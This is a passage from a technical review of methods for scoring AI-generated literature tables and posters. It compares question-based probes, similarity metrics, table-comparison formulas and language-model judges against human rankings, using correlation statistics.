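| Newman and colleagues | 42.9% | 43.0% | 98.6% |
| Iterative batches | 57.3% | 57.5% | 98.0% |

Some of these figures can't be shares of exactly 300 answers (294 out of 300 is 98.0%, and 295 is 98.3%), so they may be averages over several annotators or runs. Random answers with the same "yes" rates would match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, works out at 0.94 to 0.97, so the agreement is high.

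The table also gives a way to test the worry that GPT-4o might be too ready to answer "yes". If the people were right whenever they disagreed with it, GPT-4o wrongly answered "yes" to only 1% to 2% of the questions that deserved a "no". It made the opposite mistake on about 2% of the questions that deserved a "yes", or 4% for tables built from a single prompt. If e is the rate of wrong "yes" answers and m is the rate of wrong "no" answers, then the gap between two systems' "yes" rates shrinks as follows:

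measured gap = true gap × (1 − e − m)

With both rates at 2%, a true gap of 20 points becomes 19.2. Errors this small have little effect. They are also about equally common for all four methods, so they don't give any method much of an advantage.

### Sound questions and a sound score

Together, the two checks are good evidence that GPT-4o writes questions that fit the source table and answers them much as a person would. They don't test whether the questions are worth asking, since even a trivial question can fit the table and be answered correctly. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap for prose, where nearly all the questions were answerable but many question sets were incomplete.

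Correct answers can also produce an unfair score. When a generated table has a column that the reference lacks, a judge would mark GPT-4o's "no" to a precision question about that column as correct. Even if judges marked 100% of the answers correct, the score could still penalize every true and useful addition.

In the second check, the accuracy of single answers was a poor guide to the total. The one-paper-at-a-time method and the iterative method have almost the same "yes" rate, 57.1% and 57.3%, but their final scores are far apart. The next table compares the sampled "yes" rates with the full results for tables built by GPT-4o, averaged over columns, cells and comparisons.

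| Method | "Yes" rate in the sample | Average recall | Average precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in one prompt | 39.1 | 39.9 | 33.9 | 36.7 |
| One paper at a time | 57.1 | 52.5 | 27.2 | 35.8 |
| Newman and colleagues | 42.9 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Iterative batches | 57.3 | 60.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |

This is probably because the sample contained mostly recall questions. With 300 questions, a "yes" rate is uncertain by nearly 6 points either way, and all four rates are within that distance of the average recall. An equal mix of recall and precision questions would have given the one-paper-at-a-time method a "yes" rate of about 40%. Wang and colleagues don't say which model built the sampled tables, but the one-paper-at-a-time method has much higher recall than precision with all five models.

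If this is right, the second check barely covered precision, where the two methods differ by 21 points, compared with 8 points on recall. The first check may have included precision questions, but its results aren't broken down by method.

Even if every answer is correct, a gap of 17.5 points in F1 may not reflect a real difference in quality. The one-paper-at-a-time method produces wide tables with many empty cells. Readers might find these tables as poor as their F1 scores indicate, or they might not mind ignoring the columns they don't need. Finding out would require experts to rate or rank complete tables, which Wang and colleagues did not ask them to do.

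Language models now judge whether documents are relevant to a search query, and research on search engines has compared how accurately they judge individual documents with how accurately their judgments rank search systems. In *NormasTCU* (2026), three models and four experts judged 812 pairs of queries and Brazilian legal documents on a scale from 0 to 2, and the researchers used the judgments to rank 15 search systems. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini's judgments gave a ranking closer to the experts'. On a common score that rewards putting relevant documents near the top, its Kendall's tau was 0.92, compared with 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared more automatic judges and found that they varied widely in how well they matched human labels but hardly at all in how well they ranked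 the systems.

A judge that is equally lenient towards every system can be wrong about many documents and still rank the systems correctly, while a more accurate judge can rank them wrongly if its few errors mostly affect one system. So 98% agreement on single answers doesn't replace a check of the final scores, and a lower figure wouldn't have proved those scores useless.

### Swapping the question writer and the answerer

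Wang and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on which models do the scoring. They randomly sampled 50 tables, balanced by size, and had one model write the questions and another answer them. They then compared the scores and rankings across combinations of model and table-building method.

| Question writer | Answerer | Largest change in F1 | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change order |
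|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 1.8 points | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1.9 points | 0.70 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 2.1 points | 0.68 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 2.0 points | 0.69 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | not given | 0.78 | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o | not given | 0.74 | 13% |

The last column follows from the definition of tau. Without ties, every pair is either in the same order or in opposite orders, so

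share of pairs that change order = (1 − tau) / 2

A tau of 0.70 therefore means 15% of pairs changed order. If the test covered all five models and all four methods, there were 20 combinations and 190 pairs, of which about 28 changed order.

These rankings are not stable by the usual standard in search research, although Wang and colleagues call them stable. Ellen Voorhees, who studied how much search engine rankings depend on who judges the documents, found that rankings based on different human assessors generally have a tau above 0.9. As *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) explains, she concluded that two evaluations with a tau of at least 0.9 should count as equivalent, because no finer comparison is possible. She considered the differences noticeable below 0.8. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports even higher agreement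 for question answering, a task closer to this one. In a 1999 competition with 41 systems, rankings based on one human judge had an average tau of 0.956 with the official rankings from a panel of three.

This standard may be too strict for a small test. In *NormasTCU*, which had only 46 queries, two of the four experts' rankings had a tau of 0.54 against the combined judgments of all four. Those two experts had left about 90 to 100 documents unjudged, which may explain part of the difference. One person's ranking can evidently be less stable than the rankings in the arXiv2Table swaps.

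On the other hand, tau can be misleadingly high when some systems are much worse than the rest, because any evaluator can tell those from the others. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), tau between human and automatic judgments was 0.89 for all 75 search systems but 0.84 without the bottom 15. Some of the arXiv2Table combinations are also clearly weak, so tau among the best ones may be below 0.70.

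The size of the score changes is more reassuring. If no F1 score moves by more than 2.1 points, two combinations can change places only when they start within 4.2 points of each other. With GPT-4o, the iterative method scores 10.5 points higher than Newman and colleagues' method, so none of the four swaps with a reported maximum change should reverse that result. But when both models use the iterative method, GPT-4o leads GPT-4o-mini by only 1.3 points, and a different evaluator could easily reverse their order. The score is therefore stable enough to support the paper's main claim, but not to rank models that are a point or two apart.

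However, the small changes in F1 are hard to reconcile with the modest tau. In the full benchmark, about 60 of the 190 pairs have schema F1 scores within 4.2 points of each other, and nearly half of those would have to change order to produce a tau of 0.70. Yet schema F1 changed by only about half a point on average. A rough calculation suggests that independent changes of this size would reverse about 3% of all pairs, whereas a tau of 0.70 requires 15%. Perhaps Wang and colleagues calculated tau in a way that adds noise, for example by ranking the methods on each table separately and averaging the results.

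Two further tests would make the swaps easier to interpret. The first is to run GPT-4o twice in both roles and compare the two rankings. Some pairs in the rankings would change order even without a new model, because GPT-4o's output varies between runs at the setting used and the comparison questions use randomly chosen pairs of cells. The second is to replace GPT-4o in both roles. GPT-4o kept one role in every swap, but a new model will have to fill both once OpenAI withdraws it.

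### How accurately models read tables

GPT-4o's accuracy of 97% or more is much higher than language models achieve on many other tests of reading tables. In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked models 700 questions about tables taken mostly from Wikipedia. When the tables were given as text, GPT-5.2 answered 57% to 58% correctly, depending on the format, and Gemini 3 Flash 65% to 66%. Open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters answered 16% to 53% correctly.

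These results are weak evidence of how often a strong model misreads a simple table. Ahsan and colleagues chose half of the questions for their difficulty, taking ones that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had mostly or often got wrong when reading images of the tables. They also required an exact match with the expected answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format was marked wrong. Questions that require verifying a statement, as the arXiv2Table questions do, were easier than those that require a calculation or a list of several items.

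The sizes of the table and the model also matter. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) tested models on tables of different lengths. The simplest questions asked for one value, such as the description of a particular airline, though finding it could require combining two tables.

| Model | About 2,000 tokens | About 4,000 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
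|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 76% | 50% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 69% | 64% |

The small models handled short tables but failed almost completely on long ones, while GPT-4o-mini declined only slightly. The average arXiv2Table reference has about 13 cells, which makes it far shorter than any of these tables and helps explain GPT-4o's high accuracy. But some references have more than 30 papers, and the audits don't report accuracy by table size, so most of the sampled questions could have come from small tables, where errors are least likely.

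A yes-or-no answer can also be right even though the model misread the table. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, looked for responses that cite a wrong value or leave out a relevant part of the table. On questions about Wikipedia tables, such errors appeared in 36% of responses from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 16% with 4 billion and 14% with 8 billion. The rate was 6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion. Llama 4 Scout is larger still but had a rate of 46%, which Yang and colleagues link to its lack of a reasoning stage. Telling the 8-billion-parameter model to use only the table and not to misquote it lowered its rate slightly, from 14.0% to 12.5%.

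The same model also judged claims about tables from scientific papers as true or false. It misread the table in 14% of its responses, but about two thirds of those responses still reached the right verdict. For instance, a model that misreads a dataset's size as 1,260 videos instead of 1,200 will still correctly conclude that it is larger than a dataset with 585. Such mistakes don't affect a score based on yes-or-no answers, but the answerer's accuracy overstates how well it reads. All these error rates are approximate, because the researchers detected the errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was right 93% of the time in a manual check.

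Row order can also matter. In tests described in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), three models detected different errors in a table after its rows were rearranged, although the contents and the correct answer stayed the same. Generated tables can list their papers in any order, so a model might give different answers for two tables with identical contents.

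Language models are more reliable when they only have to mark an answer against a known correct value. Wolff and Hulsebos gave a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters 350 answers to simple lookup questions, half of them deliberately wrong. It accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and rejected 99.2% of the wrong ones. BERTScore couldn't separate the two groups. arXiv2Table doesn't need this marking step, so it avoids wrongly rejecting about 4% of correct answers, but its answerer still has to find the information in the table.

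A cheaper answerer that made more reading errors would make it harder to tell systems apart. If its error rate were 15% in each direction, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 14 under the formula above. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reports a similar effect for search engines, using the much older GPT-3.5. In that study, 72% of the pairs of systems differed significantly under human judgments, but only 65% did under GPT-3.5's.

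Errors that are equally common for every system would not change the ranking of the systems, except by chance. But a weak model is likely to make more mistakes on wide tables with many empty cells, which would lower the scores of the one-paper-at-a-time method in particular. GPT-4o showed no sign of this, agreeing with people on 98.2% of the questions about those tables. Anyone who replaces GPT-4o with a smaller model would need to repeat the check for each method and include the larger tables.

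## Similarity scores and question probes ranked against human judgments of tables

The checks of arXiv2Table did not show whether its scores rank whole tables as readers would. Two benchmarks test this for about a dozen other scores. In each, people ranked several versions of the same table, and researchers measured how closely each score's ranking agreed with the human ranking. Neither benchmark includes arXiv2Table's yes-or-no questions, so the evidence on question probes comes from QuestEval. Here, QuestEval used a language model to write questions about both a source text and a table.

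### Tables with deliberate errors

Pancholi and colleagues built TabXBench from 50 tables on subjects such as finance, sport and film. A language model drafted five altered versions of each table, and people checked them. The alterations range from reworded headings and changed units to missing rows and wrong numbers.

One of the tables lists greyhounds' times over five distances. One altered version gives the distances in metres instead of yards, though one conversion is slightly wrong, with 325 yards becoming 297.48 metres instead of 297.18. Another keeps the distances but has invented names for all the dogs and shuffled times and dates.

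*TabReX* introduces a larger benchmark, TabReX-Bench, with 710 tables on finance, health, sport and general topics from Wikipedia. A language model wrote code that produced twelve versions of each table. Six change only the presentation, for instance by reordering rows, converting units or paraphrasing values. The other six change the content, for instance by deleting or swapping columns or altering numbers by up to 50%. A language model also wrote a paragraph about each table, because QuestEval and the new TabReX score compare a table with a text instead of a reference table.

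According to both papers, some annotators were authors. The teams also overlap. Tejas Anvekar and Vivek Gupta worked on both benchmarks, and Aparna Garimella, who worked on TabReX, had earlier helped create TabEval.

The next table gives Spearman correlations with the human rankings. The last column covers actual model-generated tables, which TabReX tested separately. BLEURT is a small model trained to predict human ratings of sentences, and P-Score is a language model's rating out of ten.

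| Score | TabXBench | TabReX-Bench | Generated tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| chrF | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| BLEURT | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| P-Score | 0.30 | 0.49 | – |
| TabEval | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| QuestEval | – | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| TabReX | – | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| TabXEval | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

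On TabReX-Bench, QuestEval's correlation is twice that of ROUGE-L, and only TabReX and TabXEval do better. But QuestEval does slightly worse than ROUGE-L on the generated tables, so the TabReX-Bench result alone doesn't show that questions are a much better guide to a table's quality than shared words.

### How TabXEval and TabReX work

TabXEval compares a candidate table with a reference table:

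1. A program pairs the headings, rows and cells that are identical in the two tables.
2. A language model pairs the rest, allowing for synonyms, abbreviations, merged columns and tables with their rows and columns switched. It writes out a single table in which each cell holds both values, with a dash where one is missing.
3. The model compares the two values in each cell. It records their data types and units, anything missing, and the size of the difference.
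4. A formula turns the errors into a score.

TabReX compares a candidate with a source text by turning both into graphs of facts:

1. A language model breaks the text into triples such as (Alpha, size, 585).
2. A program turns each filled cell of the table into a triple, using fixed rules.
3. The program pairs triples whose subject and property match, and a language model pairs the rest. It also records differences between values and any facts that appear on only one side.
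4. A formula turns the errors into a score.

The two formulas are nearly the same. Each adds up penalties of the form

penalty = weight of the error × weight of the unit × (number of errors / total number of units)

The worked examples in both papers use the same weights. Missing information has a weight of 1, extra information 0.9 and wrong values 0.8. Columns have a weight of 1, rows 0.9 and cells 0.8. For a wrong number, the penalty is also multiplied by 0.9 and by the relative size of the error. A lower total is better.

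In the invented example of two video datasets, the reference has three columns and six cells. Candidate R, with its renamed headings, gets no penalty from TabXEval if the language model pairs the headings correctly. Candidate S has the sizes 585 and 1200 the wrong way round, so its penalty is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × (615/1200 + 615/585) / 6 = 0.15

Suppose a third candidate copies the reference perfectly and adds a correct column for the year of publication. Its penalty is 1 × 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.30, so TabXEval would rank it below S, which has both sizes wrong. Different weights could reverse the order, and Pancholi and colleagues intend users to adjust them for each field, but choosing weights requires deciding how many wrong numbers are as bad as an extra column.

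TabReX is also limited by the text it uses, because a paragraph of four to seven sentences can't cover a large table. When people listed the facts in 30 of these paragraphs, they found about 12 in each, while the tables in the six source datasets average about 70 cells. If a table contains a wrong value that the paragraph doesn't mention, TabReX has no text to check it against. QuestEval has the same problem on this benchmark, so both might do better with a fuller text.

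The TabReX team also used the hand-made lists to test the method's first step. The facts that GPT-5-nano extracted had an F1 of only 0.26 under exact match, because the model worded them differently. F1 was 0.91 with a language model as judge and 0.85 with embeddings. The team then scored 30 tables using either the hand-made lists or lists from one of three models. The scores had Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.83, which the team calls stable. By Kendall's tau, however, 16% to 21% of table pairs changed order, slightly more than when Wang and colleagues swapped models in arXiv2Table. The comparison is a little harsh because the 30 tables were unrelated. When TabReX ranks versions of one table, they all share the same list of facts, so some of the errors should cancel out.

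### What the human rankings measure

The annotators' instructions in both benchmarks closely resemble the two formulas. Annotators were to look first for missing columns, then for extra columns, missing rows, extra rows, missing cells, extra cells and, last, the severity of wrong values. Read literally, the instructions rank the table of invented greyhounds above a version with the right names and times but an extra column of dates.

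The raters were instructed to penalize missing and extra columns most heavily, although it isn't clear how literally they followed the instructions. This favors scores that do the same. The rankings measure how closely a table resembles the reference according to particular priorities, and a researcher who needed the greyhounds' times might rank the versions very differently.

Even with this advantage, TabXEval reached only 0.44 on TabXBench. On a form completed for one altered version of each table, its answers and people's answers had Pearson correlations of 0.997 for rows and columns and 0.951 for cells. Most of the disagreement in the rankings therefore probably comes from how the formula weighs the errors, or from inconsistency among the people, rather than from how TabXEval counts errors.

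TabXBench's small size adds to the uncertainty. With five versions to rank, the Spearman correlation for one table has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the order is random, so an average over 50 tables would have a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between ROUGE-L at 0.21 and BERTScore at 0.19 is too small to be meaningful, and even TabXEval's lead of 0.14 over P-Score could be partly chance. That lead also depends on the language model, since TabXEval had a correlation of 0.44 with GPT-4o, 0.37 with Llama 3.3, 0.33 with a Qwen model and 0.30 with Gemini 2.0 Pro.

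TabReX-Bench is much larger, but half of its versions are harmless, which makes high correlations easier to get. Suppose a score could detect whether a table's content had changed but had no idea how badly. It would give all six harmless versions one value and all six harmful versions another. If people ranked every harmless version above every harmful one, the tied versions would have average ranks of 3.5 and 9.5, and the correlation with the human ranks of 1 to 12 would be

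rho = covariance / (product of standard deviations) = 9 / (3.45 × 3) = 0.87

This simple detector would beat every score in the table. It would also give equal scores to 30 of the 66 pairs of versions, or 45%, which matches TabXEval's reported tie ratio. TabXEval's correlation of 0.80 isn't far from the detector's 0.87. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since TabXEval's formula can produce many different totals, but it suggests that much of TabXEval's success comes from recognizing harmless changes.

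Some ties on this benchmark are correct, although *TabReX* treats ties as a fault because a score with many ties can't separate one table from another. The six harmless versions contain the same facts, so a score of factual content should be the same for all of them. That alone would tie 23% of pairs. TabEval's tie ratio is under 1% and QuestEval's is 3%, so both must often give different scores to tables that differ only in layout or wording.

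Averaging TabXEval and QuestEval gave a correlation of 0.32, well below the 0.80 and 0.63 they reached separately. An average rarely does so much worse than both of its parts. One possible reason is that TabXEval's formula adds up errors while QuestEval counts correct answers, so a plain average would partly cancel them out. If so, the two scores might still be useful when combined another way.

### Tables that models really generated

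For the last test, the TabReX team had versions of two open models, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, generate tables from texts about finance, healthcare and sport. The team used three kinds of prompt, including the Map&Make method. Annotators then ranked the tables for structure, factual accuracy and coverage.

The large differences on the edited tables mostly disappeared. TabXEval fell from 0.80 to 0.24, QuestEval from 0.63 to 0.28 and TabEval from 0.49 to 0.25. ROUGE-L was the only score that didn't fall. *TabReX* describes QuestEval as better than the scores based on words and embeddings, but it ranks below both ROUGE-L and BLEURT in the paper's own figures.

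TabReX had the highest correlation with the human rankings, at 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in those rankings. ROUGE-L was only 0.06 lower. The paper doesn't report how many generated tables people ranked. If they ranked five candidates for each of 100 texts, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05, and most of the ordering among the methods that scored between 0.24 and 0.33 could be due to chance.

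One likely reason an advantage on edited tables doesn't carry over to generated ones is that some edited tables have a new layout but no errors, so a score can do well by detecting whether anything is wrong. Generated tables tend to have at least a few errors each, so a score has to judge which errors are worse.

An edited table also starts as a copy of the reference, so most of its headings and values remain and are easy to pair. Exact match works better on edited tables too, because the share of unchanged cells is a fair guide to the amount of damage. When a model chooses its own wording, exact match no longer tracks quality, which explains its fall from 0.46 to −0.01. TabXEval's pairing step also becomes harder, since a generated table may split one column into three or leave out a whole section. A pairing error can turn a correct column into one missing column and one extra column, which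 are the errors the formula penalizes most heavily.

The edits also come from a list, and the two formulas account separately for deleted rows, extra columns and altered numbers. Models make some mistakes that fit these categories less well, such as giving a correct figure for the wrong period.

People probably find generated tables harder to rank too. The paper does not report how much annotators agreed on these rankings, so we cannot tell how close 0.39 is to the best any score could achieve.

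### Benchmarks and scores from the same makers

New scores tend to do best in their makers' own tests. TabEval did much better than BERTScore when Ramu and colleagues tested both on tables with varied headings, but it came last on TabXBench, with a correlation of −0.04. TabXEval came first on TabXBench but second to last on the generated tables in the TabReX study. TabReX came first on those tables, but this comparison includes no test of it on another team's benchmark.

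This can happen without bad faith. People who think layout matters will include many layout changes in a benchmark and will also build a score that handles them. They also know how to run their own method properly, while a rival method may need a different prompt or model. But TabEval's low correlation on TabXBench partly reflects a real weakness. Pancholi and colleagues print three altered tables. One is missing a column, another has missing rows and wrong figures, and the third has players' names cut down to initials and many other changes. TabEval gave them 96, 93 and 98 out of 100, scores too close together to rank the tables well.

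In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set explicit targets for their scoring program. They work at LlamaIndex, which sells software for reading documents, and their benchmark scores how accurately such software copies a page. They first decided how serious each type of error is. A critical error, such as a changed amount, must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page, and a harmless change must not lower it at all. A coding agent then revised the scoring program to meet these targets, and people reviewed the changes.

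For tables, the resulting score penalized none of the harmless changes, while the company's previous score had penalized 80% of them. An early version was too lenient when a misplaced decimal point turned 35 into 3.5. After a change to one rule, the share of such errors that lowered the score by at least 10 points rose from 56% to 98%. But Doulcet and colleagues used these kinds of edits to develop the score, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it would do on another team's test.

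Their rule about page length does address a problem with the TabXEval formula, which divides errors by the number of cells. The ToTTo tables in TabReX-Bench, which come from Wikipedia, average 142 cells. In a table that size, a number that is wrong by 50% would add only 0.002 to the penalty, while an extra column would add about 0.16, or 80 times as much. In a budget, the wrong number could easily be the more serious error.

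### Asking a language model for a score

The simplest alternative is to show a language model both tables and ask how good the candidate is. This did poorly on TabXBench, where P-Score had a correlation of 0.30. A prompt that asked the model to rank the versions reached 0.29, and one that asked it to fill in the error form reached 0.23. Splitting the work into several prompts, with or without step-by-step reasoning, gave 0.29 to 0.30. When the model filled in the form in one go, its answers had Pearson correlations of 0.31 and 0.41 with people's, compared with 0.997 and 0.951 for TabXEval.

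*Beyond String Matching* reports much better results for tables copied from PDF files. Its judges saw the reference and the copy, listed up to five errors, and gave a mark out of ten. The next table compares some of these judges with two rule-based scores. TEDS treats each table as a tree of HTML tags and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The version of GriTS shown here compares the text of the cells in the two grids.

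| Score | Pearson correlation with people | With a one-line prompt | Cost per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDS | 0.68 | – | – |
| GriTS, content | 0.70 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.89 | $7.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.91 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | 0.85 | $0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.81 | 0.72 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | $0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.76 | 0.80 | $0.28 |

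The best judges agree with the average human rating about as well as each human rater agrees with the average of the other two (correlations of 0.84 to 0.93). The choice of model matters more than the prompt, since Gemma with one line of instructions did better than GPT-5.4 nano with the full prompt. Gemma is also an open model, so researchers can keep using the same version. It costs $0.18 per 1,000 pairs, so judging one system's 1,957 arXiv2Table tables would cost about 35 cents if the tables were of similar length. Question probes with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $110.

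One of the paper's examples shows the reason for the gap between the judges and the rule-based scores. A program read 1.12 as 112 and dropped the minus sign from −2.8. Each error changes a single character, so it barely lowers a string-comparison score. The same program left formatting codes around some correct numbers, which lowers the score far more even though the codes don't mislead readers.

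The 0.93 may be too high. To help the raters find small errors in large tables, the researchers showed them a list of possible differences written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers note that two judges that had not helped write the list came within 0.02 of Claude, so Claude gained little over them. But the list could have raised all the judges' correlations by drawing the raters' attention to the kinds of errors that language models detect. The leading judges also agree with each other more closely than the raters do, which suggests that the judges share some tendencies.

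The tests also differ too much for the result to overturn the one from TabXBench. The model judges of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o. They and the human raters had nearly the same general instruction, to judge whether the content had survived, whereas the annotators for TabXBench had a detailed order of priorities. Average marks for the 21 programs that produced the PDF tables ranged from 2.1 to 9.6 out of ten, and some programs often missed tables entirely. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, while picking the best of five similar versions of one table is a harder task.

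Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a similar task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite copied a table from an image and then revised its copy seven times. The same model scored each version out of 100 without a reference. It gave the same score to 37% to 49% of pairs of different versions, depending on the dataset.

On 476 financial tables, choosing the version the judge marked highest lowered the average TEDS score by 0.006 to 0.018 compared with keeping the first copy, depending on how ties were broken. A perfect choice would have raised it by 0.019. On 272 tables from a wider range of documents, the judge's choices achieved 20% to 28% of the possible gain. Stronger judges, including a Claude Opus model, did no better than random choice on a sample of 75 financial tables.

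In *Beyond String Matching*, a preview of the same Gemini model was given a reference and had a correlation of 0.91. The reference and the closeness of the versions Kim compared probably both explain part of the contrast. However, Kim used TEDS to decide which version was best, and TEDS penalizes harmless formatting differences, so some of the judge's choices may have been better than they look.

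None of these studies compares direct judging with yes-or-no questions on the same tables, so it is unknown whether questions rank tables better than a strong judge that can see the reference. Questions do show which facts are missing, which a single score doesn't.

### One method, two rankings

Two teams used different scores to test the iterative method for literature-review tables, which revises the columns after each small batch of papers. Their results therefore offer another way to compare question probes with embeddings.

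Using GPT-4o and question-based scores, Wang and colleagues found that their method beat Newman and colleagues' method on schema F1, by 55.2 to 46.4. Padmakumar and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' method and scored the columns with BERTScore, averaging F1 over many thresholds. The adapted method scored 0.254, lower than the 0.267 for joint prompting, in which the model sees all the papers in one prompt.

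The iterative method found more of the reference's columns in both studies. Recall rose from 47.9% to 59.4% in Wang and colleagues' study, and the recall area rose from 0.281 to 0.312 in Padmakumar and colleagues' study. The studies disagree on precision, which Wang and colleagues found rose from 45.0% to 51.5%, while Padmakumar and colleagues found that the precision area fell from 0.265 to 0.230.

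It would be tempting to blame the scores, but much else differed:

| | Wang and colleagues | Padmakumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers supplied | The table's own papers and similar ones that don't belong | Only the table's own papers |
| Request | A rewritten caption, checked for leaks | A question written by a model that had seen the reference |
| Output | A complete table | Columns only, each with a definition and format |
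| What the rival method reads to choose columns | Titles and abstracts | Titles and abstracts, or full papers |
| Source of the iterative method | Their own design | Adapted from the other team |

Whether the models read full papers or abstracts can change the result. In the comparison that gave 0.254 and 0.267, the iterative method used full papers and joint prompting used only abstracts. When joint prompting also used full papers, its F1 area was 0.257, practically level with the iterative method's 0.254. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and full papers for both methods, the iterative method scored higher, at 0.239 compared with 0.228.

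How much the requests reveal about the columns may matter even more. When a request hints at the columns, a model can write a good schema from one prompt, and reading the papers repeatedly may only lead it to add columns that nobody asked for. The model has more to learn from the papers when the request hides the columns. The irrelevant papers are a less likely explanation. The iterative method was better at rejecting them, but its F1 for choosing papers was only 3 points higher than that of Newman and colleagues' method, while its schema score was 9 points higher.

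Running both scores on the same generated schemas would isolate the effect of the score. If the order of the two methods still depended on the score, people would need to rank a sample of the schemas to find out which order was right.

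## Quizzes for generated posters, surveys and knowledge graphs

A program can try to match a table's columns and cells to those of a reference table, but posters are less regular. Two good posters about the same paper may divide it into different panels, show different figures and share almost no sentences. Two surveys of one field, or two knowledge graphs of one article, can differ just as much. Question probes still work in these cases because the answerer only has to find the information somewhere in the output.

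### PaperQuiz

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Poster*, paired 100 papers from three AI conferences with the authors' own posters. The average paper has about 12,000 words and the average poster 774, so the authors left most of each paper out. To score a generated poster, the researchers designed a test called PaperQuiz:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads the paper and writes 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Fifty "verbatim" questions ask for details such as a dataset or a parameter setting. Fifty "interpretive" questions ask about the paper's purpose, approach and conclusions.
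2. Six vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, answer from a picture of the poster. They stand in for readers ranging from casual to expert. Three are open models (versions of LLaVA, Phi-4 and Llama 4) and three are proprietary (o3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).
3. For each answer, the model has to name the part of the poster that supports it, or reply "NA" if the poster doesn't contain the information.
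4. The raw score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six readers.

"Interpretive" is a generous name, since the instructions to o3 say that the paper must state every answer explicitly.

Pang and colleagues also measure how much a generated poster looks like the author's. They turn both images into embeddings with a version of CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text together, and take the cosine similarity. The next table shows this similarity alongside the quiz scores. PosterAgent is the team's own system, OWL is a general-purpose agent and PPTAgent is a slide generator. All four generators in the table use GPT-4o.

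| Poster | Image similarity | Verbatim | Interpretive | Raw score | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.53 | 67.2 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Author's poster | 1.00 | 54.9 | 63.4 | 59.2 | 111.8 |
| PosterAgent | 0.75 | 51.1 | 65.4 | 58.2 | 116.1 |
| OWL | 0.54 | 39.9 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 100.8 |
| GPT-4o, drawn as an image | 0.76 | 39.9 | 60.4 | 50.2 | 100.4 |
| PPTAgent | 0.50 | 25.8 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 62.5 |

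The posters that GPT-4o drew directly as images look most like the authors' posters, but much of their text is garbled. GPT-4o rated their clarity at an average of 1.05 on a five-point scale. Candidate S, the table with the wrong sizes, similarly resembled its reference almost perfectly. On the verbatim questions, which did reveal the problem, the GPT-4o posters scored 15 points below the authors' posters.

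### Cramming the poster with text

A designer can raise a poster's quiz score by adding text. The full paper is the extreme case and has the highest raw score in the table. Pang and colleagues therefore adjust for length:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 + 1 / max(1, L/W))

L is the length of the poster's text and W is the median length of the authors' posters. The multiplier is 2 for any poster up to the median length, 1.5 for one twice as long, and about 1.08 for a full paper. A poster of median length that scores 60% and one twice as long that scores 80% therefore both end up with 120. Readers weren't asked whether 20 more points are worth twice the reading, and they might not agree. Posters shorter than the median get no higher multiplier, so a designer loses nothing by filling the poster up to that length.

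Posters made by the papers' own authors have a slightly higher raw score than PosterAgent's, 59.2 against 58.2, but the length penalty puts PosterAgent ahead. Pang and colleagues write that the authors' posters do best once the penalty applies, which contradicts their own table. The order changes because about half of the authors' posters are longer than the median for that group, which lowers their average multiplier to 1.89, while PosterAgent's is almost exactly 2.

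### Readers who already know the answer

The papers date from 2022 to 2024, so the models may have read many of them in training. Even a reader who has never seen a paper can sometimes pick the most plausible of four options. The "NA" rule is supposed to prevent both, but it relies on the models obeying it. An obvious control would be to give them the questions without a poster. Pang and colleagues report no such control, though their separate results for open and proprietary readers give some idea of what it might find:

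| Poster | Verbatim: open | Verbatim: proprietary | Interpretive: open | Interpretive: proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 51 | 83 | 48 | 82 |
| Author's poster | 52 | 58 | 49 | 78 |
| PosterAgent | 53 | 49 | 52 | 78 |
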